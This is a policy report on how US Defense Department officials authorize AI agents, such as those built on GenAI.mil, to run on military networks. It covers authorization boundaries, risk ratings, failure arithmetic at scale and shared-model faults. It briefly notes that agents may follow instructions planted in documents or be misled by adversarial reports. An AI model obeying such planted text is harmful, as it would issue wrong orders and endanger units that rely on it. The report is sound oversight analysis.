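# Authorizing Officials, Authority to Operate and Risk Acceptance for AI Agents on Defense Networks

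## How the US military approves a computer system for use

An authority to operate (ATO) is the written approval a computer system needs before it can run on a US military network. A senior government official, called the authorizing official, judges the risk that remains once the system's safeguards are in place and signs the approval to accept that risk on the government's behalf. The approval usually lasts for a fixed period and often carries conditions. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, requires an ATO for weapons, control systems and office software. By 2026 it had extended the practice to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions instead of only replying to questions.

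A staff office at a military headquarters that turns incoming reports into movement orders might want an agent to read its shared files, work out which units and vehicles are free, and draft the orders for an officer to check. Even if the software already exists, the office needs approval to use it. *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the Department of Defense (DoD) instruction that governs the process (number 8510.01), requires a system to hold a valid authorization before it begins operations. An office that skipped the early paperwork must still complete the rest. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a checklist from DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for offices that want to use AI, includes the question of who the authorizing official is and lists the 2022 instruction as a resource.

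The example is partly real. Since December 2025, DoD has offered its staff commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and in March 2026 it added a tool called Agent Designer (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all 3 million of the department's personnel can use the tool to build assistants, without coding, that take in several data sources, carry out multi-step tasks and write after-action reports or memos. *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, published by The Next Web, reports that they built more than 100,000 agents in under five weeks. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that people were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week, and the outlet reported that the agents have a formal ATO for unclassified work. Reviewing 100,000 agents individually in five weeks would be impractical, so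 the ATO presumably covers the platform on which people build them.

### What an AI agent consists of

An agent has five main parts. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, including proposals for the next action. The standing instructions describe the job and its limits. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as searching a folder, querying a database or sending a message. Memory is whatever the software keeps from one step or one day to the next. Credentials are the accounts, keys and certificates that other systems check before they give the agent access.

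These parts work in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model its instructions, the user's request and anything relevant from memory. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the software runs the tool under the agent's credentials and returns the result. The model then outputs another step or signals that the job is finished. The agent in the movement office might search the shared drive for the latest vehicle report, find that it is two days old, and look for a newer one in the maintenance database before writing a draft, all without anyone having specified that sequence beforehand.

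A chatbot, by contrast, only produces an answer. Breaking Defense makes the same distinction, describing an agent as able to take a user's instructions and act on them, for example by replying to emails or updating software. A person can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent may have already sent the mistaken email. Ordinary software also acts and can do damage, but a programmer specified its sequence of operations in advance, and a reviewer can in principle read the code to see what it will do with a given input. An agent chooses its sequence of operations while running, partly in response to the text it has just read.

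An official can therefore learn rather little about the risk from the model alone. Two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks if one can only save drafts to a folder and the other can issue orders under an officer's account. DoD has or plans agents that do much more than draft. MeriTalk (2026) reported in October 2026 that Army Cyber Command was building a workforce of agents to help operate, defend and attack networks, with a human in the loop for all of their work so far. The Army was also preparing its first awards for Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that respond to intruders on Army networks within limits that a human operator sets.

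The division into five parts is common in engineering but has no official status in DoD policy. The glossary of the 2022 instruction has no entry for agents or artificial intelligence, so an agent enters the process like any other system. DoD bases that process on federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies. That guidance, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), says a "system user" may be a person or a process acting on a person's behalf. Under that definition, the movement office's agent can be both part of the system under review and a user of the file store and the maintenance database.

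### From the statute to one official's signature

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), in the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems in proportion to the harm that a breach or disruption could cause. The agency head must delegate the authority to ensure compliance to the chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of information technology. The agency head must also ensure that senior officials secure the systems supporting the operations they control. This includes assessing the risk, testing the safeguards and reducing risk to "an acceptable level".

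Congress did not demand zero risk, so somebody has to decide when the risk is acceptable. The statute's section on agency responsibilities refers only to senior agency officials and never uses the phrase "authorizing official." NIST's guidance supplies that title and the duties. By its own terms, the guidance does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes much of what the military runs, unless the officials in charge of those systems approve its use. DoD's instruction adopts the NIST process for all DoD systems, including national security systems.

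Federal law gives DoD unusual latitude in two ways. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets information security policy for most of the government. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* requires OMB to delegate this power to the Secretary of Defense for DoD systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission. The U.S. Code's *44 USC 3506* also lets the Secretary of Defense and the secretary of each military department appoint their own CIOs, whereas a civilian agency has one CIO at the top.

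Authority is therefore spread across many officials. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the head of each component (a military department, a combatant command, a defense agency) appoints an authorizing official for every system that the component runs or that others run for it. For systems that serve a whole mission area, such as warfighting or business, a principal authorizing official can make the appointment. Some posts come with the role, such as commander of US Strategic Command, who is the authorizing official for nuclear command, control and communications. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the delegation through the DoD CIO to the services and commands, and from them to the individual official. This is consistent with the instruction if the power to appoint, which belongs to component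 heads, is distinguished from the duty to answer for compliance, which runs through the CIOs. Carroll writes that the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, for fields including aircraft, finance and civil engineering.

The authorizing official must be a government employee or service member. NIST calls the role "an inherent U.S. Government function", and DoD forbids its authorizing officials to delegate it to anyone outside government. The official can delegate nearly all of the work to a designated representative within government, but not the decision or the signature. The assessor, who tests whether the safeguards work, can come from outside government. NIST's guidance allows an individual, a group or an organization to do the job, and Carroll confirms that independent contractors do it.

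The duties suggest why this split exists, though neither NIST nor DoD argues for it at length. An assessor reports on facts, such as whether a safeguard exists, runs as intended and has the effect described in the plan. A competent company can establish those facts as well as a government office can, and sometimes better. An official who accepts risk, by contrast, decides that a mission is worth exposing the agency, its people, other organizations and the country to harm that may still occur. A contractor has no authority to commit the public to that exposure, and one that built the system would also profit from its approval. NIST adds that authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the mission it supports, and so have the standing to weigh one against the other.

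### The people around the decision

The system owner is the person or office responsible for building, running and maintaining the system. In DoD, the system owner keeps the security plan and oversees patches, accounts and updates within the terms of the ATO. The owner often shares this work with a program manager, who runs the acquisition. If the movement office buys its own agent, the system owner may well be someone in that office. If the office builds an agent on a shared platform, the platform's owner is responsible for most of the important work.

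Information owners have authority over particular sets of data, including who may use them and how. NIST says that they keep this responsibility after sharing the data, and that a single system may hold information from several owners. The movement office will have to deal with this early, because it can be an agent's system owner and still own almost none of the data the agent reads. The roster of drivers probably belongs to the personnel staff, the vehicle records to the maintenance staff and the threat reports to the intelligence staff.

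The default assessor in DoD is the component's chief information security officer, who can formally delegate the work. The authorizing official decides, within law and policy, how independent the assessor must be from the people who built the system.

The approval process exists to serve users but gives them a weak role. The 2022 instruction has system owners appoint a user representative to speak for the user community's operational needs, but it does not give that representative primary responsibility for any task. Carroll's claim that military instructions do not formally recognize the operational user is therefore slightly too strong, but right in substance.

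### The seven steps

These people carry out a process called the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The Department of Defense version has seven steps and 47 tasks.

The first step, Prepare, includes 18 of the tasks. For the whole organization, leaders assign roles, state how much risk they will tolerate and publish a list of shared safeguards that individual systems can use. For the system itself, the authorizing official sets the authorization boundary, which defines the components that the ATO will cover. The system owner and the information owners identify what kinds of information will pass through the system. The system owner and a security officer then carry out an initial risk assessment, and the system owner registers the system.

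In the Categorize step, the system owner describes the system and works with the information owners to rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. For the movement agent, these losses would mean a leaked order, a corrupted order, and an agent that is down on the morning of a move. The office may well worry most about a corrupted order. The authorizing official or the designated representative approves the categorization, which is the basis for choosing safeguards.

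The Select step produces the security plan. A control is a safeguard or requirement, such as logging what users do, and NIST's catalog holds more than 1,000 of them. Carroll says most military systems end up with several hundred. The system owner starts from a standard set and tailors it. Security architects and officers then sort the controls into those the system supplies, those it inherits from a common control provider (an organization that runs safeguards, such as a login service, for many systems) and those the two share. The owner also writes a strategy for monitoring the system once it is live, and the authorizing official or their representative approves the plan.

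In the Implement step, the system owner and the common control providers put the controls in place. They also correct the plan wherever the finished system differs from it, so that the assessor does not test against an outdated description.

In the Assess step, the authorizing official or the official's representative first chooses an assessor. The assessor drafts a test plan, gets it approved, runs the tests and writes a report of findings and recommendations. The system owner fixes the weaknesses that can be fixed immediately and lists the rest in a plan of action and milestones, with a schedule for fixing them.

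In the Authorize step, the system owner gathers the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action into a package and submits it. The authorizing official determines the risk, decides how to respond to it and issues the decision document, which completes the package. Possible outcomes include an ATO, an ATO with conditions, an interim authorization to test, and a denial.

The Monitor step lasts as long as the system does. The program manager or system owner tracks changes to the system and its surroundings, assessors retest controls, and program managers oversee a review at least once a year. The authorizing official keeps deciding whether the risk is acceptable and can downgrade or revoke the approval at any time. The last task is to plan the system's disposal.

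The authorizing official has an assigned task in every one of the seven steps except Implement. An office that finishes its agent and only then asks for a signature has misread the process, because the official should already have set the boundary, approved the categorization and the plan, and picked the assessor. In September 2025, DoD announced a scheme to replace its use of the RMF, but the order of work stays the same. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* includes a chart that maps the five new phases onto the seven old steps.

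### Impact levels and networks

DoD grades cloud services by impact level, based on how sensitive the information in them may be. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information (material that is not secret but is still restricted by the government), and level 6 is for secret information. The Department of War describes every tool on GenAI.mil as certified for level 5. Level 5 has more demanding and more expensive requirements than level 4. Carroll explains that the choice between them depends on whether the system counts as a national security system, a term officials interpret differently. The U.S. Code applies the term to systems that involve command and control of military forces, among others. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military missions, but that criterion excludes routine administrative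 uses such as payroll and logistics. The same software could look like command and control when an agent uses it to draft orders sending combat units forward, and like logistics when an agent uses it to book trucks for a furniture delivery.

DoD also runs separate networks for separate classifications. The NIPRNet carries unclassified work, the SIPRNet carries secret work, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Approval on one network does not automatically carry over to another, because an ATO covers a combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission. Carroll notes that using the same program for a different mission currently requires a separate ATO. If the movement office wanted its agent to read sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that could expose sources and methods, it would need an ATO from the intelligence community as well as DoD's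 approval. The intelligence community's authorizing officials get their authority from the CIO of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A few military officials hold authority from both DoD and the intelligence community and answer to both CIOs.

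## What an authorizing official decides when accepting risk

An authorizing official who accepts risk formally decides to run a system despite its residual risk, which NIST defines as the portion of a risk that remains once security measures are in place. The official has the authority to refuse, and signing commits the organization to operating with that risk. The signature does not make a failure less likely or less harmful.

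*Managing Information Security Risk* (NIST SP 800-39, 2011) lists acceptance as one of several responses to risk. The movement office could use any of them for its agent. It reduces the risk of a wrong order if an officer reads every draft. It avoids the risk if the agent only summarizes reports and cannot write orders. It transfers the risk if a contract makes the vendor pay for any damage, and shares it if the office and vendor split the cost. NIST points out that a transfer does not change the likelihood or the harm. This matters to a military user because a payment from the vendor does not help a unit that ran out of fuel when its trucks went elsewhere. Most approvals presumably combine these responses, so that the official accepts only the risk that the office could not sensibly reduce or avoid.

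The official has limited freedom to accept risk. Under the 2022 Department of Defense instruction, the official's decision must reflect the organization's risk tolerance, which the agency head sets and the component's CIO communicates. Even if the risk is acceptable, the system must meet the requirements of the commanders who run cyberspace operations. Component heads must choose officials with relevant expertise in the technology, which for an agent presumably means knowing something about how AI models fail. Carroll writes that the people who assess systems rarely combine deep knowledge of new commercial software with knowledge of the threats, the mission and the approval process. The officials above them are probably not much better informed.

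The instruction's definition of "cybersecurity risk" is too narrow for agents. It covers only losses that result from a cyberattack or a breach, but an agent that misreads a table and sends fuel trucks to the wrong depot has done harm without any attacker. The test for authorization is broader, because the official must decide whether the risk to operations, assets, individuals, agencies, commands and the nation is acceptable, and the test does not mention an attacker. An official who counts an agent's own mistakes therefore has support in the text, and NIST's method for rating risk explicitly includes errors and accidents.

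### Rating one agent

That method is in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), number 800-30, one of the publications that DoD's process follows. The assessor starts with a specific event, such as a wrong order, and estimates how often it will occur. For errors and accidents, the guide rates more than 100 times a year as very high, 10 to 100 times as high, 1 to 10 times as moderate, less than once a year but more than once a decade as low, and anything rarer as very low. The assessor then judges how likely the event is to do harm when it occurs, and a first table combines the two estimates into an overall likelihood.

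Impact has its own scale. Negligible effects are very low, limited effects low, serious effects moderate and severe or catastrophic effects high. Very high is for events with multiple severe or catastrophic effects. A second table then turns overall likelihood and impact into a level of risk:

| Overall likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
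|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| High | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

NIST offers these tables as examples that organizations can adapt. A rating inside DoD could differ because DoD keeps its own values and guidance on the RMF Knowledge Service, a website open only to people with approved digital certificates.

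In a hypothetical example, the movement agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and drafts a wrong order in one of every 100,000. That is three or four wrong orders a year, which is a moderate frequency. An officer reads every draft and will probably catch the error, so harm is unlikely and the overall likelihood in the first table is low. The impact is high because a wrong order could send a convoy down a mined road, but high impact combined with low likelihood makes the risk low.

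If the office lets the agent send orders without the officer, a wrong order becomes highly likely to do harm. The overall likelihood rises to moderate, and so does the risk. If the office then raises the volume to a million tasks a day, the agent produces about 3,650 wrong orders a year. The likelihood becomes very high and the risk becomes high, although the model, its instructions and its error rate are the same. Bringing back the officer would return the assessed risk to moderate, but reading a million drafts a day at one minute each would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

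The ratings also depend on judgments that reasonable assessors could make differently. If an assessor expects a tired officer to miss some errors, and so rates harm "somewhat likely" instead of "unlikely", the original low rating becomes moderate. Carroll notes that researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have studied the subjectivity of the process and the difficulty of quantifying risk. But DoD's instruction requires the designated risk to match the most severe threat to any single component, so the office cannot lower the rating by averaging a dangerous tool that sends orders with a harmless one that searches folders.

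For deliberate threats, the NIST guide replaces the frequency scale with judgments about the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. An error rate of one in 100,000 on ordinary reports is very weak evidence of how the agent will handle a report written to mislead it, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works and then reuses it.

### The arithmetic of scale

If each task has probability *p* of going wrong, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the hypothetical rate of one in 100,000, an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day has about a 97% chance of taking at least one harmful action in a year (365,000 tasks). The chance on any single day is only 1%, so an office could watch the agent for a month, see nothing wrong and conclude that it is safe. At a million tasks a day, the expected number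 of harmful actions is ten a day.

At 1,000 tasks a day, keeping the yearly chance of an error below 5% would require an error rate of about one in seven million. If one in 100,000 of the roughly 180,000 weekly agent sessions on GenAI.mil went badly wrong, there would be about 94 bad sessions a year. Nothing published shows that DoD's agents fail at this rate, and the measured failure rates of real models vary with the task and the test. But a failure rate that sounds negligible for one task can mean regular failures across a department of 3 million people.

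The 97% figure depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful for agents. Agents on one platform may share a model, standing instructions and a source of data, so a faulty update or a misleading document could affect all of them on the same day. Suppose that the agent never errs on ordinary days, but that on one day in 1,000 a shared fault makes 1% of its tasks harmful. The average rate is still one in 100,000. At 1,000 tasks a day, the chance of any harm in a year falls from 97% to about 31%, but a bad day produces about ten wrong orders. At a million tasks a day, there would be long stretches with no wrong orders and then about 10,000 in one day, instead of a steady ten a day.

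The average number of harmful actions is the same in both cases, so an official who looks only at the average will miss a difference that can change the risk rating. For the agent that sends 1,000 orders a day without an officer's check, the harmful event under a shared fault is a bad day, which comes less than once a year and so has a low frequency. The first table still gives a moderate overall likelihood, because a bad day is highly likely to do harm. But ten wrong orders together could have several severe effects, which raises the impact from high to very high and the risk from moderate to high.

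Shared faults also weaken the safeguard of having a second agent check the first. If the checker misses one error in 100 in testing and the two agents fail independently, harmful actions get through once in 10 million tasks. If they use the same model, the checker may well misread the same document in the same way, and the real rate could be close to the first agent's original rate of one in 100,000. A checker built on a different model, or a fixed rule such as a list of permitted destinations, would be less likely to fail along with the agent.

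An official would need to know which agents share a model to judge this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a DoD instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires software teams to record the models and versions they use to write or test code. A similar record for agents in operation would let an official see how many of them a single faulty update could reach.

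### The four decisions

DoD's 2022 instruction names four decisions an authorizing official can make but leaves their definitions to the restricted Knowledge Service. The edition it replaced (Department of Defense, 2014) defined them. Those definitions are no longer binding, but they are a good public guide to what the terms mean.

- **Authority to operate.** The overall risk was acceptable and no missing or failed control carried a high or very high risk. The approval lasted up to three years, or longer if the system had a continuous monitoring program that met DoD policy.
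- **Authority to operate with conditions.** The system had failed controls with a high or very high risk that nobody could fix immediately, but the mission needed it. The official had to review the approval within six months.
- **Interim authorization to test.** Testers needed live data or a live network to finish their work. Permission normally lasted less than 90 days, and staff could not use the system for real operations during that time.
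- **Denial.** The risk was unacceptable. A new system stayed off the network, and a system already in operation had to stop.

NIST's list for federal agencies is slightly different. In the copy of its text that the software company Rise8 publishes, the list has four entries: approval to operate, common control authorization for safeguards that many systems share, authorization to use, and denial. It does not include permission to test.

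Permission to test suits agents. The movement office could run its agent on real incoming reports for two months while the staff kept writing the actual orders by hand, then compare the agent's orders with theirs. An official can also set conditions that restrict what the agent does without changing the model, such as allowing it to save drafts but not send them, or limiting it to one depot. Limiting the number of tasks per day would limit the expected number of harmful actions. These examples are hypothetical, since the terms of DoD's approvals for agents are mostly not public.

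Refusal also carries risk. CTTSO, a DoD office that develops counterterrorism technology, warns that a prototype that does not meet the cybersecurity requirements could be denied authorization, leaving the people who asked for it unable to use it. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems while critical fixes waited for approval. That is one person's account, and it concerns fixes to existing software, but it shows why an official cannot treat denial as the safe choice. An official deciding whether to authorize an agent is comparing its errors with those of the tired staff officers who would otherwise do the work.

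### Unfixed weaknesses and expiry dates

Approved systems usually have known weaknesses, which the system owner has listed in the plan of action and milestones. After the approval, the program manager oversees the repairs and their funding, and the authorizing official tracks whether they happen. The official must also tell the system's operators about the possible effects of any remaining risk.

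The 2022 instruction describes the plan as covering "unacceptable risks", which seems at odds with approving the system. This probably means that the official will tolerate a weakness for the months it takes to fix it, but not permanently. That approach works for a missing software patch, which has a remedy and a plausible completion date. It is less suitable when a model sometimes follows instructions planted in the text it reads, because nobody has a complete remedy for that weakness. The office can schedule limits around the model, such as removing its access to outside documents, but if it promises to repair the model itself, it may be unable to deliver. The official would do better to accept the weakness openly or avoid the exposure.

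An expiry date forces someone to look at the system again even if nothing has obviously gone wrong. It also limits how long an official's decision stays in force under a successor. Three years is a long time for an AI product, though, because a vendor may replace the model several times before the approval expires. The official can revoke the approval sooner.

### When the risk is high or very high

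Before anyone issues an ATO for a system with high or very high risk, the component's CIO must review it and document "concurrence or non-concurrence", and can also give directions. This rule is in the 2022 instruction, which appears to be still in force. CSIAC, an information center that tracks DoD cybersecurity policy, recorded no new edition between January 2024 and August 2026 in its *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*. The Department of War lists the instruction under the same number, with the department's new name in the title. The Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, but that announcement did not by itself cancel the instruction.

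The 2014 edition allowed a system to run with high or very high risks only with the component CIO's permission, and the office had to get permission again if the risk remained after a year. The 2022 edition requires the CIO to record an opinion but does not state that a non-concurrence stops the approval. On a literal reading, an authorizing official could approve the system despite the CIO's objection. Few would want to, because the objection would be on file and the CIO can issue directions. The Knowledge Service may also contain a stricter rule.

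Components can add their own levels of approval. An amendment to the Department of the Air Force's instruction 17-101 divides its authorizing officials into two ranks. A subordinate official, at least a colonel or a GS-15 civilian, may sign when the residual risk is moderate or lower. A senior official, at least a brigadier general or the civilian equivalent, must approve every plan of action for high or very high risks.

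Both rules depend on the rating, so the judgments that go into the rating also determine who sees the case. With the hypothetical movement agent, the CIO would learn of 1,000 unchecked orders a day only if the assessor allowed for a shared fault instead of assuming independent errors. Even in good faith, a team that wants its system in use has an incentive to accept the simpler assumption that errors are independent.

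### Whose risk the official accepts

An authorizing official's authority usually covers the systems of one component, but an agent can affect systems beyond it. Suppose 30 commands share a maintenance database and one of them lets its agent change records there. If the agent corrupts the database, it harms all 30 commands, though only one benefited from using it. Accepting that risk arguably exceeds the official's authority, because an official who speaks for one command cannot consent to harm on behalf of the other 29, which never weighed the benefit against the danger and may not know the agent exists.

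The case is stronger when many officials make such decisions. Suppose that each of the 30 commands runs its own agent, that each agent has a 5% chance per year of badly corrupting the database, and that the agents fail independently. Each of the 30 officials might reasonably accept a 5% risk for the sake of the mission. But the chance that at least one agent badly corrupts the database in a given year is about 79%, and no official has considered or signed for that risk. If the agents share a model, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is probably lower, but several agents might damage the records together.

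One reply is that the official signs for the government, not just for a single command. The approval standard supports this. NIST's text, in Rise8's copy, requires the official to find the risk to "other organizations, and the Nation" acceptable before issuing an ATO, and DoD's version includes other agencies and commands. Officials would have little reason to assess risk to others if they had no power to accept it. But being required to consider harm to others does not by itself give an official the power to impose it on them, and the text does not settle how far that power goes when another official is responsible for the system at risk.

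In practice, the official's signature is not the only approval needed. The database has its own authorizing official, who accepted the risk of running it, and its information owners decide who may use the data. The Department of Defense's general cybersecurity instruction, 8500.01, provides for sharing security documentation with officials in other organizations so they can make their own decisions about risk. The department's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) sets separate procedures for links between networks with different security levels.

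Two bodies above the individual officials deal with shared risk. The Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group reviews authorization problems that involve risk to the wider community and gives officials guidance on connecting systems. An official who disagrees with its decision can appeal to the DoD Information Security Risk Management Committee. That committee authorizes connections for enterprise systems, across mission areas, across security domains and with partners outside DoD. It can also accept a risk on behalf of the whole department, in which case the organization that receives the system is not allowed to refuse to deploy it. The 29 other commands therefore have no veto, but a superior body can take their interests into account, which is how a military organization ordinarily settles such conflicts.

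This answers the objection where an agent needs a new connection, because someone other than the agent's sponsor will examine it. It is less convincing where the connection already exists. If an officer's account can already change records in the maintenance database, and the agent works through that account, the database receives the same kind of request as before and its owners may have no reason to review anything. They approved access for a person who makes perhaps 20 changes a day, while the agent might make 20,000. Whether that increase counts as a significant modification, which would require a new review of the system, depends on guidance in the restricted Knowledge Service.

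The committee's duties include managing risks to the whole department, and the combined risk from many agents on one model seems to belong there. But the 2022 instruction sets no threshold, in number of agents or reliance on one model, at which an official must refer the matter upward. The claim that officials exceed their authority is too strong as a general rule, because DoD gives them a duty to judge risk to others and requires other approvals too. The claim is persuasive for an agent that reaches shared systems through access that their owners granted to a person. An official can avoid the problem by restricting the agent to the command's own records until the owners of the shared systems agree to its use. For the movement office, that might mean writing orders from a two-day-old vehicle report when the maintenance database has a newer one.

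## What counts as the system when the software is an AI agent

Before anyone can approve the movement office's agent, somebody has to decide whether the maintenance database is part of the same system or a separate one that the agent connects to. The authorization boundary records that decision. NIST's online glossary entry *system boundary* excludes separately authorized systems, even if they connect to the system under review. The maintenance database has its own authorizing official, so it lies outside the agent's boundary, but whoever approves the agent has to consider the requests it will send to the database.

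NIST gives organizations a lot of freedom in setting a system's boundary. In the copy of its guidance that Rise8 publishes, the system is whatever an organization puts inside the boundary, and the parts should generally be under the same direct management. In *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems*, a set of study notes that also includes NIST's text, the authorizing official sets the boundary with input from the system owner, based on who is responsible for the mission, the management or the budget. A clear boundary is especially important when an outside company operates part of the system, as the vendor of a commercial AI model often does.

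Program managers and contractors often forget that an ATO also covers the people and procedures of one mission. According to Carroll, they assume they can use software for their own mission because a cloud service has provisional approval, the software is on an approved list, or another program has an ATO for it, though none of these is enough alone.

One office might use an agent to summarize meeting minutes while another uses an identical agent to draft convoy orders. A missed error wastes an afternoon in the first office but could lead to the loss of a convoy in the second. The offices may also differ in who checks the drafts and how carefully. An official who examined only the software could not rate the impact of an error or its likelihood of doing harm. Ordinary software usually needs some engineering before it can serve a new mission, but a user can redirect an agent by typing new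 instructions.

### Which parts are inside the boundary

This section adds the surrounding software and the data connections to the earlier list of an agent's parts, because different people control them. The table shows a plausible arrangement for an agent that a staff member builds on a shared platform. The arrangement is inferred from how such platforms generally work, since DoD has not published the boundary of its own platform.

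| Part | Who can change it | Where it probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The vendor, while the platform owner chooses which versions to offer | Inside the platform's boundary |
| Surrounding software | The vendor and the platform owner | Inside |
| Instructions | The person who built the agent, at any time | Stored inside, though no official has read them |
| Tools | The platform owner supplies them and the builder selects from them | Inside, though they may act on systems outside |
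| Data connections | The platform owner and the owner of each data source | The connecting software is inside and the source often outside |
| Memory | Anyone whose work with the agent adds to it | Inside, with contents that change daily |
| Credentials | The office that issues accounts | Often outside, in a login service that many systems share |

The model's place in the system is fairly clear. According to Fortune (2026), the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. The vendor can still change how every agent on the platform behaves by supplying a new version of the model. Whether such a change needs a new authorization decision is a question for continuous authorization.

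Instructions fit the framework less well. An official who authorizes ordinary software can require developers to test and record each change to its code. A clerk's paragraph of instructions can change an agent's behavior as much as a new software release, but the platform stores it as user content, like a memo. Memory raises a similar difficulty, because text the agent saved on Monday can affect a task on Friday. An official can approve the storage of instructions and memory without knowing what people will put there. That approval is sensible only if the agent's tools and credentials limit the damage bad instructions could do.

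### What DoD approved on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened with one commercial product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Department of War said Gemini could retrieve passages from documents and check its answers against Google Search. The public search index is presumably outside the authorization boundary, so the platform has had at least one outside connection from the start.

The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, a January 2026 message, allowed Marines, civilians and contractors to use the platform on government equipment for controlled unclassified information, but not for classified information, personally identifiable information or protected health information. Under those terms, a Marine Corps movement office could not have given the agent a driver roster, because a roster contains personal information. The message lists tools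 for building agents, connections to Marine Corps data and programming interfaces to other systems as future features.

Agent Designer, which DoD added in March, turns a user's description of a task into an agent. The department advertised that users could share their agents with teams "for immediate deployment". Some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

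An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that the agents have an ATO at level 5 and that DoD maintains it through a framework with "clear operational boundaries", but did not describe those boundaries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the approval covers only agents that read files and produce drafts, or also agents that change records elsewhere. They also cannot tell whether an authorizing official made a new decision in March or treated the agent builder as another feature of an approved product.

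Accounts differ on how long it took to build the first 100,000 agents. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said "two weeks later" at a conference on 23 April, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The official who spoke to Breaking Defense counted more than 103,000 by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available. The five-week figure fits MeriTalk's report that DoD unveiled the tool on a Tuesday, apparently 10 March, more than six weeks before Glassman spoke. Glassman had just mentioned that DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was releasing agents, so he may have been counting from that release.

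The same official counted 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages only about 11 sessions per agent. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions a week, so most of the others must have had very few, and many were probably experiments. Later totals are hard to reconcile. The American Bazaar quotes a DoD statement that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in the platform's first five months. In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Stanley, who heads the CDAO, put the figure at more than 100,000.

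On 31 August 2026 DoD added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Work on the ChatGPT version had begun in February, and an OpenAI official had expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A defense official told the outlet that people should have access to several models because they may prefer one for a certain task. The new products have their own ways of saving and reusing work. The Department of War lists "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a purpose, among ChatGPT Mil's main features, and its announcement for Grok mentions persistent projects and reusable "playbooks".

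Each announcement describes its product as accredited at level 5. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, also describes the earlier GenAI.mil as hosting a link to the department's version of Gemini. This suggests that GenAI.mil may be an entrance to several separately approved products and that "the platform's ATO" is more than one document. If so, an office that rebuilds its Gemini agent in ChatGPT Mil should not assume the same boundary and conditions apply.

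The choice of models can also change for contractual or legal reasons, so an agent could lose its model even if it has worked well. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that DoD had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude as well, but the plan collapsed in a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. DoD then designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August, a federal judge ruled those actions illegal.

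### A use of the platform, or a new system?

Suppose a clerk builds an agent in ten minutes and 40 colleagues start using it. One could say that the clerk has merely used an approved platform, much as someone who writes a formula uses an approved spreadsheet program, or that the clerk has created a new system, which serves a mission no official has assessed and needs its own authorization decision.

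The Marine Corps treats an AI agent built on a shared platform as a use of that platform. Under its *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (July 2026), a capability that Marines build on a shared platform needs no further cybersecurity action, including under the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, if it operates "within the scope" of the platform's ATO. The listed platforms include GenAI.mil, the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control program that Palantir supplies.

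The Corps still reviews capabilities on these platforms every quarter against its portfolio rules, and it advises organizations to consult its AI working group and the manager for their functional area before they start building. Any use of personal or health information needs a privacy impact assessment and specific approval, whatever the platform's accreditation. The movement office would therefore need permission beyond the platform's ATO to use the driver roster.

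Scale is a good reason for this policy. If a review took one working day per agent, reviewing 103,000 agents would take more than 400 person-years. Many of those agents have probably had less than a day of use. The platform also supplies common controls, such as login and logging, that there is little reason to reassess for every agent.

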